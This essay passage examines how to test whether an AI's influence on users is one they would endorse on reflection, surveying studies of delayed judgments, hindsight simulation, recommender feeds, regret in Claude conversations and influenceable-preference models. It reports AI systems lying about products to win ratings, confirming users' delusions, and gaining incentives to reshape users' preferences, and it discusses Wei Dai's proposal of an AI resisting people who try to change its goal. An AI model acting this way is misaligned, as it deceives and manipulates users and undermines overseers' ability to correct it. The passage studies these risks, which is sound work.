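One reason is that informed people still disagree. After the weekend in Dallas, Democrats rated American participation in the Paris climate agreement at 9.1 on average, and Republicans at 4.5. Suppose a shopkeeper supports closing the street because of the optimized leaflet, and 60% of residents support the closure after a deliberative poll. She could easily belong to the other 40%. Even if most residents turned against the closure, she might have good reasons of her own to stay in favour.

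Averages also hide individual changes, as they did with the leaflets. In Luskin and colleagues' data, a group's average rating on an issue changed by 0.09, less than half as much as the average person's rating did. The shopkeeper might also have reached a different verdict with other neighbours, since researchers assign the seats at random.

Deliberative polls also normally have no baseline input, because they compare people before and after deliberation rather than people who received different messages. They ask participants about the proposal, not about what influenced their first opinions. Researchers could change both by randomly giving participants the ordinary or the optimized leaflet before the first survey and adding the influence question at the end of the weekend.

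That would provide an actual reflective judgment from each participant, but only a rough prediction for the thousands of residents who stayed at home. If 30 of every 100 participating shopkeepers who had read the optimized leaflet rejected its influence, a shopkeeper who had read it and stayed at home would have roughly a 30% chance of doing the same, assuming that those who came were typical. Knowing more about her might improve the estimate, but getting her own verdict would require asking her.

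## Applying the test to AI outputs

Companies that run chatbots and news feeds mostly record users' immediate reactions, such as clicking a link or pressing a thumbs-up button, though they could ask for a considered judgment weeks later. A system trained on these reactions learns to produce whatever people approve of at first. Researchers have tried several ways to replace immediate reactions with later or better-informed judgments, and have begun to look for regret in records of real conversations.

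### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

A student may like a video lecture after 30 seconds but think much less of it after five hours of checking its facts. The slow rating is more useful, but collecting millions of them is impractical. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many fast ones, then training an algorithm to predict the slow judgments that nobody had made. Evans's slides for a talk on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, described an agent that would take the action with the highest approval after slow judgment, much like Christiano's approval-directed agent.

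The researchers built two tasks and collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In the first task, people estimated, without looking anything up, the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise the answer during the next 60 seconds, and could revise it again during a further 180. In the second task, people judged whether a politician's statement was true, with a search engine and longer time limits.

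To imitate a cheap dataset, the researchers then hid most of the slow judgments from their algorithms. In the hardest version, the algorithms saw only a person's fast judgment of a question in 90% of cases. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predictions and people's actual slow judgments. Each figure is the square root of a mean squared error that Evans and colleagues reported.

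| Method of prediction | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 37 | 37 |
| Regression, with all the slow judgments in the training data | 31 | 35 |
| Regression, with most slow judgments hidden | 34 | 36 |
| Assume that everyone is certain of the right answer | 46 | 49 |

Hiding most of the slow judgments made the regression only slightly worse, which supports the basic idea. But the regression was never much better than guessing 50% every time. The last row shows that knowing the truth isn't enough to predict what people will conclude, because after several minutes many are still unsure or wrong.

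The regression also predicted the same answer for everyone on a given question, because it used other people's answers to that question and ignored both its wording and who was answering. The reflective endorsement test needs a particular person's verdict, and the data did little to help the algorithms predict one. Evans and colleagues couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally accurate and differed only by noise. They also found that slow judgments differed less from fast ones than they had hoped, and that each task had too few questions for the algorithms to learn much from the text. They concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the data-collection app as discontinued.

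Today's language models can make much better use of the text, but another problem remains, which is that none of these questions came from someone trying to exploit the reader. In the data, confident fast judgments rarely changed when people had more time. An algorithm that learned this pattern would be badly prepared for a successful exploit, which might produce a confident fast judgment that the person would later drop.

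### Ratings after simulated consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave evaluators more information instead of more time. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated what happens next and asked for the rating afterwards.

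This changes what the chatbot learns. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A set is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. In the simulator, the set on offer has a 20% chance of having 8K, but the chatbot's enthusiasm persuades her that the chance is 90%.

- Her immediate rating reflects an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.
- Her rating after a simulated purchase reflects, on average, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

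If the chatbot raised her confidence to 99%, the first figure would rise and the second would stay the same. This is true even if the simulator is wrong about televisions, as long as it makes its prediction without using the chatbot's claims. Exaggeration can still lead to a purchase, but it can't improve the simulated result.

The researchers trained small language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the adviser could see the features of three options, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave feedback by comparing two conversations at a time. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers separately scored the customer's actual benefit: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided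 by the price paid.

When the shopping chatbot learned from immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's benefit fell below zero. In one example, it said two of the three products had 8K resolution when none did. When it learned from feedback given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and it reported that no product met the requirement.

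Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, and half used each version of the chatbot. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
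|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. This is good evidence that a later rating can reveal a problem that an earlier one misses. However, the researchers chose the requirement, so there was a known right answer, and a buyer who needed 8K resolution and didn't get it had a clear reason to object. People who bought nothing learned nothing more before the second rating, so it couldn't reveal that a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase.

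Questions of value are harder to fit into this method because it models each user as having fixed preferences that the AI doesn't know. In this model, a conversation can change what the user expects and does, but not what they want. Suppose a chatbot persuades Nadia that an evening of poker is the best part of a week, and she then rates a simulated evening. The simulation could correct a false belief about her chances of winning, but it would not show whether she should judge the evening by her tastes before the conversation or after it.

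### Recommenders and conflicting preferences

News and video feeds have a similar problem even when they contain no false claims. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

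In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, the impulsive self automatically moves on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The thoughtful self gets value from each item until, at some random point, it has had enough. Every item also uses time that the user could have spent elsewhere.

Suppose a video the user wants is worth 1.5 units, an unwanted video is worth nothing, and watching either takes time worth 1 unit. If a user who has had enough still watches another video with probability p each time, they watch p/(1 − p) extra videos on average. That is one extra video when p is 0.5 and four when p is 0.8. The table uses invented numbers to compare four feeds.

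| Feed | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More interesting | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Harder to leave | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to leave | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both raise viewing from 11 videos to 14, but one leaves the user better off and the other worse off. A company that measured only viewing time could not tell them apart. Users would not keep watching 19 videos on the last feed, because a thoughtful self that foresees a loss doesn't open the app. Viewing can therefore rise as a feed becomes more compulsive and then suddenly drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey". The company in their model wants to help its users, and its only mistake is to assume that they want whatever they watch.

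Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones, much as many economists do with present bias. They also don't observe anyone reflecting, so to use the model, a company would need other evidence of what its users value.

One way to get evidence is to ask people. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. Participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained one set of models on the actual preferences and another on the ideal ones.

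In the main experiment, 6,488 new people said how likely they were to read or save 42 of the articles. Each person then got a recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article one model predicted they would most want to read, some got the one the other model predicted they would ideally want to read, and others got one at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they chose it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles.

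| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Khambatta and colleagues concluded that both users and companies could benefit from recommendations based on ideals. The results show that people can click on and enjoy one article more but judge another to be more beneficial to them.

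That assessment came minutes after the recommendation, in the same survey. Nobody checked a month later whether readers of the finance tips had saved money or were still glad to have read them. People may also call an article beneficial because they think a sensible person would. Mill wanted his judges of pleasure to set aside any feeling that they ought to prefer one, but the word "ideally" seems to prompt that feeling. Personalization also raised ideal ratings only slightly. In the training data, people gave the article chosen for them an average ideal rating of 68 out of 100, compared with 65 for the single article that was most popular by that measure.

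Another limit on asking people is that they may not know the answer. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that people often can't explain their preferences because they know what they decided intuitively but not how they decided it. The students who chose worse jams and posters after listing their reasons had the same difficulty. The paper recommends combining what people say with what they do and with signs of their state of mind, such as how fast they use an app.

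### Looking for regret in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two academic groups and Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for what they call situational disempowerment. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

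The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't hold that view. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their position, which the person sends because they are short of time. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

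A transcript seldom shows someone's lasting principles, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That model also checked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

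| Type | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column restates percentages from the paper. The model also looked for actual harm in conversations with only moderate potential, so the cases in the last column aren't necessarily a subset of the severe ones. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in less than 1% of those about software.

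Users often asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or what to text next, and they usually accepted the answer. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already suspected. If the woman who distrusts her neighbour told an assistant about his late returns and it answered "CONFIRMED", as Claude did in some conversations about supposed persecution, an apparent expert would be agreeing with her mistake.

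The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users seem to like these exchanges at the time, so training on such ratings calls for caution. But people choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

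A separate test found less cause for concern. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 responses to each. They then selected the best responses using a preference model, which scores responses by how likely people are to prefer them. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The preference model had also been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness, which may have corrected for part of the bias in raw approval, but it did not reliably discourage disempowering responses.

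### When users changed their minds

In a cluster of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted sending them. One wrote "it wasn't me", and another said they should have listened to their own intuition. These reflective judgments about an AI's influence were unprompted, so they are unusually close to the influence version of the test.

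People can regret a message only because of its outcome. Some of the messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and a man whose former partner blocks him may wish he had never sent his message, even if it said exactly what he believed. "It wasn't me" is better evidence of an exploit than "I regretted it instantly", because someone who says it is denying that the message expressed their own judgment rather than complaining about how things turned out.

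In another group of about 50 conversations, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Most said they still held the beliefs rather than expressing regret. Judging by the transcripts, the verdict version of the test would find no exploit in most of these cases. Sharma and colleagues could still count them as harmful because their definition includes the accuracy of beliefs, a standard that doesn't depend on what the user thinks.

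User ratings followed the same division. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments received fewer thumbs up than average, while those with signs of distorted beliefs received more. Anthropic described this as a reversal once people had acted on what Claude told them. The ratings are weaker evidence that people changed their minds than this description suggests, because the researchers often identified the lower-rated conversations by users' expressions of regret. People who have just told Claude that they regret following its advice tend to give the conversation a thumbs down.

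The study could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. It would miss someone who sends a message Claude drafted, loses a friend and never mentions it to Claude. Someone who realizes two years later that they had been living by an assistant's idea of a good relationship is even harder to detect. The absence of distorted value judgments in the one-week sample is therefore weak evidence of how often they happen, and Sharma and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as a likely lower bound.

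They also found that moderate or severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. They couldn't determine the cause. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Standards that developers write down

Developers train on more than user approval. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial examples generated from written specifications or constitutions, and cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude. Such a document can set a higher standard than immediate approval, for example by requiring a model to help people only in ways they would endorse on reflection.

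A model following that instruction would have to predict during the conversation what the user would think on reflection, often from a few paragraphs. The user might never reflect, so this would be the least expensive way to apply the test and the hardest for the user to check. The developer would still have to ask some users later to find out whether the predictions were right. Anthropic called the gap between how users see these exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards "a core part of the challenge."

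The 2026 persuasion experiments described earlier don't fill this gap, because they measured people's opinions without asking whether they accepted the AI's influence.

### Who reflects, and at what cost

The methods differ in whose judgment they use and in whether anyone observes it.

| Method | Who reflects | Observed or predicted | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting slow judgments | Volunteers | Observed for some answers, predicted for the rest | Minutes | People's time |
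| Hindsight simulation | A language model playing the customer | Simulated in training, observed in the test with people | None in real life | Building a reliable simulator |
| Ideal-preference recommendations | Readers | Stated by some, predicted for others | Minutes | Surveys and fewer clicks |
| Two-selves model | Nobody | Assumed | None | Finding evidence of what users value |
| Claude.ai study | Users who express regret | Observed if they say so | Until the conversation ends | Classifying many conversations |

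None of these methods involves contacting the same person weeks later to ask whether they accept an AI's influence on them. A company could do this with a small sample and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, as Evans and colleagues hoped to do with slow judgments. If severe potential for distorted beliefs occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, a company that chose conversations at random would need about 130,000 interviews to reach 100 cases. It could reach 100 with far fewer interviews by choosing mostly conversations that a classifier had flagged. It should still include some unflagged ones, because the classifier may miss the influence that is hardest to notice.

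The company would also need a baseline input, such as a more cautious answer. It could randomly give some users the assistant's usual answer and others the cautious one, then ask both groups the same questions a month later. If 30% of the first group and 25% of the second wished they had ignored the advice, the usual answer would account for about 5 percentage points of the regret. The other 25 points might arise because people bring difficult decisions to an assistant.

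## When reflection is itself steered

If a company asked users to judge its assistant's advice after a month, they would probably have kept talking to the assistant in the meantime. Some would have asked it whether the advice had been good. If the assistant shaped a user's opinion of its advice, the user's approval is weak evidence that the advice didn't exploit them.

Reflection is steered when somebody tries to produce a particular verdict by choosing what information a person considers, in what order, with whom, or which questions they consider. This is the most serious objection to the reflective endorsement test, because allowing more time for reflection doesn't remove the steering and may give it longer to work.

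The test is whether P, under the idealization I, rejects the difference between J(x) and J(b), on the assumption that the tester chose I independently of x. But if x affects what P reads during I, whom P consults or what P accepts as a good reason, then the verdict R is partly an effect of x. A sender can therefore pass the test with the same R either by sending something P would have endorsed anyway or by changing what P endorses.

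### What later approval rewards

Suppose a company tries three styles of advice on users like Nadia. The figures are invented, and the last column shows what users would have thought if the assistant had played no part in their reflection.

| Style of advice | Approve at once | Approve a month later | Would approve after independent reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Useful | 70% | 75% | 75% |
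| Steering | 65% | 90% | 30% |

Training on immediate approval favours flattery. If the company has found only the flattering and useful styles, switching to approval a month later solves its problem, much as later ratings improved the shopping chatbot. But once training has produced the steering style, the same switch favours that style instead. The company can see only the first two columns of figures, where the steering advice looks like something people learn to appreciate.

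This can happen without anyone intending it, because a reward for later approval favours lasting effects, whether they come from a sound argument or from indoctrination. The strength of this pressure depends on how easily a system can find lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied conversations about British policies and found that most of the AI's effect had gone when they asked people again 5 to 10 months later. But a typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, which is very different from daily contact.

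Steering can also make people reject an influence they would otherwise have accepted. A rival campaign could persuade residents that the council's honest leaflet about the street had manipulated them, and they would disown an opinion they had formed sensibly. The test can therefore wrongly classify an honest message as an exploit, as well as miss a real exploit.

### Where the steering can enter

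The woman who came to distrust her neighbour could spend her week of reflection reading whatever the site behind the video recommends. Every report of a local burglary might be accurate, and she might reason correctly from each one, yet never see anything in the neighbour's favour. The order of the reports also matters, because early ones affect how sceptically she reads later ones.

The site might also put her in touch with residents who share her suspicion. She may take them for independent witnesses, even though they all watched the same video. Or the site might lead her to ask instead whether she can be sure the neighbour is harmless. Nobody can be sure of that about anyone, so she will probably keep her distrust.

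Control of her standards is the hardest kind to detect. Suppose she has come to believe that sensible people treat any doubt about a warning as naivety. She could then hear the neighbour's whole story, talk to his friends and ask fair questions, and still grow more suspicious, because she would take his friendliness as a sign that he was hiding something. More information wouldn't help, because she would interpret it by the same standards.

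People can also do much of this work themselves. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants argued their own way toward opinions they had never given.

A good teacher uses all of these methods. She selects the documents, their order, the discussion groups and the questions, and tries to teach her pupils what counts as evidence. So control over someone's reflection can't be enough to make an influence an exploit. One difference is that a good history teacher would keep her selection of documents even if some pupils reached a conclusion she disliked, while a recruiter would drop any document that lost him recruits. A system trained on later approval resembles the recruiter, since it keeps whatever earns approval. But the pupil's verdict doesn't reveal how the influencer chose the material.

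### Indoctrination and sour grapes

A member of a closed sect who trusts only reflection guided by the elders is a human example of steered standards. If he joined at 30, his old friends can at least describe the man he was, and he may remember some of his earlier reasons. Someone born in the sect has no earlier self to compare with. For him, J(b) is a guess about a whole upbringing that never happened, and he might reasonably ask why the opinions of the imaginary person who had that upbringing should count against his own.

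Reflection can be steered without an influencer. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If only wants matter, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. Elster objected that the fox rejects the grapes only because he expects to go without them. He asked why a society should choose between options based on what people want when the lack of an option may already have shaped those wants.

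Elster didn't condemn every such adjustment. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately try to want only what is available, whereas the fox's desires change "behind his back".

Donald Bruckner went further in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). He argued that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it at a higher level of reflection, whether or not they ever reflect. This is close to the reflective endorsement test, and it gives a sensible answer in many cases. A runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming knows that she would never have tried it if she could still run. It would be strange, and a little insulting, to tell her that she doesn't really love swimming.

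The account is less convincing when the restriction also limits the person's ability to reflect. Suppose a girl's family keeps her out of school, and she grows up content to have no education. She may endorse that contentment, but her family has withheld some of the knowledge and confidence she would need to question it. Bruckner later wrote that he should have said more explicitly that people must reflect on more than a preference's content. Asking the girl how she came to be content would help if she could imagine the alternative in some detail, as the runner can because she has been a runner.

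### Which Bob should decide

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem into mathematical form. In the usual model of a decision-maker, a system moves between states and collects rewards according to a fixed rule. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

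In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates each exposure at −100 while he is sceptical and at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. The table shows how three exposures score, depending on which Bob supplies the ratings.

| Whose ratings count | Three exposures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |
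| Bob as he is at each moment | −100, +100, +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100, +100, +100 | +300 |

An AI that maximizes the final Bob's ratings will convert him even if it can act only once. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier objections get no weight. They compare it to the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate an answer that may already have persuaded them. The verdict version of the reflective endorsement test has the same weakness whenever the influence lasts through reflection.

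Counting Bob's rating at each moment isn't much better. The AI loses 100 on the first exposure but is ahead by the third. The researchers prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which an influence permanently replaces one set of preferences with another. If the change would make the person's long-run average rating higher than it could ever be otherwise, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause it. Making the system short-sighted removes that incentive but encourages tricks such as clickbait that do their harm later. The choice between immediate and later approval involves the same trade-off.

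Another option is to let the initial Bob decide, which works if he starts out sceptical. But if the designers measure his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will try to keep him that way, and will pull him back if he loses interest. Measuring again later may not help, because by then he would give the same answer. The initial self can also favour an influence that the later self hates. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI serving his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

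Designers could instead use the preferences Bob would have developed without the AI, which resembles comparing x with a baseline input. That gives up on helping him become wiser than he would have been alone, and it doesn't prevent every harmful influence, since Derek's natural preferences would still lead him into poetry. Designers could also treat one set of preferences as correct. The paper lists Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example, and a reflective judgment under a chosen I would be another. Somebody then has to make a value judgment about which set to use.

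Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that lets the AI act only in ways that every self the person could become considers at least as good as its doing nothing. The rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity rule but is stricter. It protects sceptical Bob, but it rules out any help that even one possible self would oppose, and in his case it permits only inaction. The researchers compared eight rules in all and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or could be impractically cautious. Wei Dai had described a similar problem. An AI that isn't sure what he wants sometimes risks corrupting his answer by asking him, but if it never asks, it may be unable to act at all.

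Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. The examples also favor the rules by assuming exact knowledge of everyone's possible preferences, which no real designer has. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self's preferences should take priority.

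The hardest problem for the reflective endorsement test is that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence is good. Suppose Bob dreads joining a support group and rates every meeting he imagines at −100, but would rate them at +100 once he was a member. In this case, many people would want the AI to encourage him. So even a complete record of what Bob approves of before and after the change isn't enough to determine whether he was exploited or helped. We also need to know something about what changed him and how.

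### An exchange about safe reflection

One response is to move the reflecting person out of the influencer's reach. In a short post on three AI safety ideas, Wei Dai imagined an AI whose ultimate goal was defined by what idealized people would conclude. These people would perhaps be simulated human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual world where nobody could manipulate them. Running the simulations would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would start by learning from real people. If those people became corrupted, the AI could stop relying on them once it was powerful enough and work out its goals afresh.

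In reply to this post, cousin_it called reflection the unsafe part and gut instinct the safety check. Wei Dai answered that people had trained their instincts on a narrow range of situations. He asked what gut instinct would lead people to do if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient. Would it be acceptable to switch the game off after saving it, or if identical copies were running elsewhere? He argued that always leaving it on isn't safe either, because it might waste resources that could do more good.

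Both of them have a point, but when someone is being steered, whether they rely on instinct or reflection matters less than when each one formed. A gut feeling that formed before the steering began is a useful check on a steered argument, but gut feeling is a poor check on the video about the neighbour, because the video steered gut feeling itself.

Rohin Shah, summarizing the post for his newsletter, raised a different objection. He thought he would often trust real people in a situation over idealized people judging it from somewhere safe. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after volunteering to undergo it. Paul Christiano replied that if someone thinks an experience would improve their views, their idealized version can choose to have it. Wei Dai added that the advantage over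 real life is that nobody forces strange experiences on idealized people before they are ready, and Shah withdrew the objection.

The reply deals with ignorance, but it relies on the person to choose their own experiences. A sect member who could have any experience he liked might ask for another retreat with the elders. Christiano also acknowledged that idealization can unavoidably distort a person in some ways. The idealized person might conclude that they are living in a simulation, or start to pursue their own interests instead of those of the person they represent. Shah saw that this could affect his example, because an idealized Hitchens might decline to be waterboarded even though the real one needed to know what it was like.

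### Keeping the influencer away

A more modest version of Wei Dai's virtual world is a rule that the seller may not contact the buyer during a cooling-off period. The rule keeps the seller from pressuring the buyer again or choosing what the buyer reads next or whom they ask. That may be most of what Nadia needs when she considers the poker site's invitation.

The rule works only if the damage isn't already done. If x changed Nadia's standards on Sunday, she still has the changed standards during a week without messages. Another participant in the exchange made a similar point about the virtual world, whose inhabitants would be ordinary people with the usual vulnerabilities, behaving better because of their surroundings. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested locking several copies of a person in a room to explore a dangerous idea, and reading their conclusion only if they passed a lie-detector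 test in which they denied finding anything harmful. But a copy that the idea had converted could sincerely deny it and pass the test.

Insulation also works better for some people than for others. Wei Dai noted that people who think their values need no further development can have an AI block every message that might change those values. But people who hope to learn from others have to let some influences in, and whoever chooses which ones has a chance to steer them. The regress therefore remains, although the chooser could be someone with nothing to gain from the verdict.

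### Fixing the procedure beforehand

Before any invitation arrives from the poker site, Nadia could decide that she will judge it after three days, with her bank statements in front of her and her sister at the table. The site then can't adjust these conditions after seeing how she responds, and Nadia can't drop the bank statements just because she has come to find them boring. This repair protects the standards as well as the facts, provided that she set those standards before the site reached her.

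However, a sender can tailor messages to a fixed procedure. A system that has learned how Nadia conducts her reviews could be rewarded for messages that survive them. She could make this harder by leaving part of the procedure to chance, for example by consulting someone chosen at random from several people she trusts.

Her rules may also stop fitting the world. *The Specification Trap*, a 2025 preprint, argues that any values fixed in advance won't fit situations that the AI system itself creates. When millions of people write with AI, for instance, "honesty" raises questions about authorship that hardly existed when the designers wrote the value down. Collecting new preference data doesn't solve this, the preprint argues, because people express the new preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong as a general claim, since people do revise their concepts, but writing down the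 procedure early does have this drawback. If Nadia's procedure requires her to consult "another person", she may later have to decide whether a chatbot that imitates her sister counts.

An amendment rule would let Nadia update the procedure, but the site may already have influenced her by the time she amends it. A ban on amendments stops the regress but makes any mistake in the original choice permanent. Wei Dai accepted a severe form of this drawback. His AI would resist attempts by real people to change its ultimate goal, because something might have corrupted those people. If the designers had described the idealized people badly, nobody could easily correct the description.

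### Comparing several paths

A tester can have a person reflect in several ways, with different sources, companions and questions, and see whether the verdicts agree. An influencer who controls only one newspaper or one group of friends then probably won't control the result. Disagreement is a useful warning, though it doesn't show which reflection the influencer steered.

The value of agreement depends on whether the paths are independent. Suppose each path wrongly clears an exploit one time in five. If the errors are independent, three paths will all clear it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that in 10% of cases the message changes the person's standards before the paths separate, so every path clears it. The chance that all three wrongly clear it rises to about 10.7%, and adding more paths can't bring it below 10%. Wei Dai made the same point about groups when he warned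 that an AI shouldn't wait for people to contradict each other before it suspects corruption, because something could have corrupted them all in the same direction.

The best remedy is to have some people reflect without first receiving the message x. The tester could randomly give some people x and others the baseline input b, let the two groups reflect separately, and ask everyone whether they would accept being moved by x. If those who received x accept it and those who received b are appalled, x may have changed the standards by which people judge it. But a good education can produce the same pattern. The comparison also needs people whom the influence hasn't reached, who may be hard to find if nearly everyone uses the same few assistants.

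The tester still has to decide which paths of reflection to include. If they include every path a person could take, some will nearly always lead to different conclusions, and the test will give no result for anything important. Excluding unreasonable paths requires a standard of reasonable reflection, which might itself be steered.

### Endorsing the process as well

In the influence version of the test, the tester asks whether P accepts how x moved them. The tester can ask the same about the reflection. Nadia would learn who chose her reading, what they left out, whom they paid and what verdict they hoped for, and then say whether she accepts having reached her opinion that way. This blocks any steering that depends on concealment. The fox, for example, could hardly keep calling the grapes sour once he learned that he does so only because he can't reach them.

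The test assumes that someone can give a full explanation that Nadia can follow. Perhaps nobody can do that for a system that found its methods by trial and error. The test also assumes that her standards for judging influence are still her own. Many of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and some might have approved of the process too, as Frankfurt's willing addict might.

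Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to include people's preferences about how their own preferences change. The model could then represent Bob's objection to being converted, not only his objection to the videos. This wouldn't settle whether his preferences before or after the conversion should count, because he may be delighted by it afterwards.

Nadia's approval of the process also came from some process, so a sceptic can ask whether she endorses that one too, and so on. Watson raised this problem about Frankfurt's higher-order desires, and adding levels doesn't solve it. In practice she can stop when she has no particular reason to suspect the next level, as people do with other evidence. That is reasonable when the poker site had no part in her conversation with her sister, but much less so if one assistant sent the invitation, recommended the reading and helped her write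 down what she thought.
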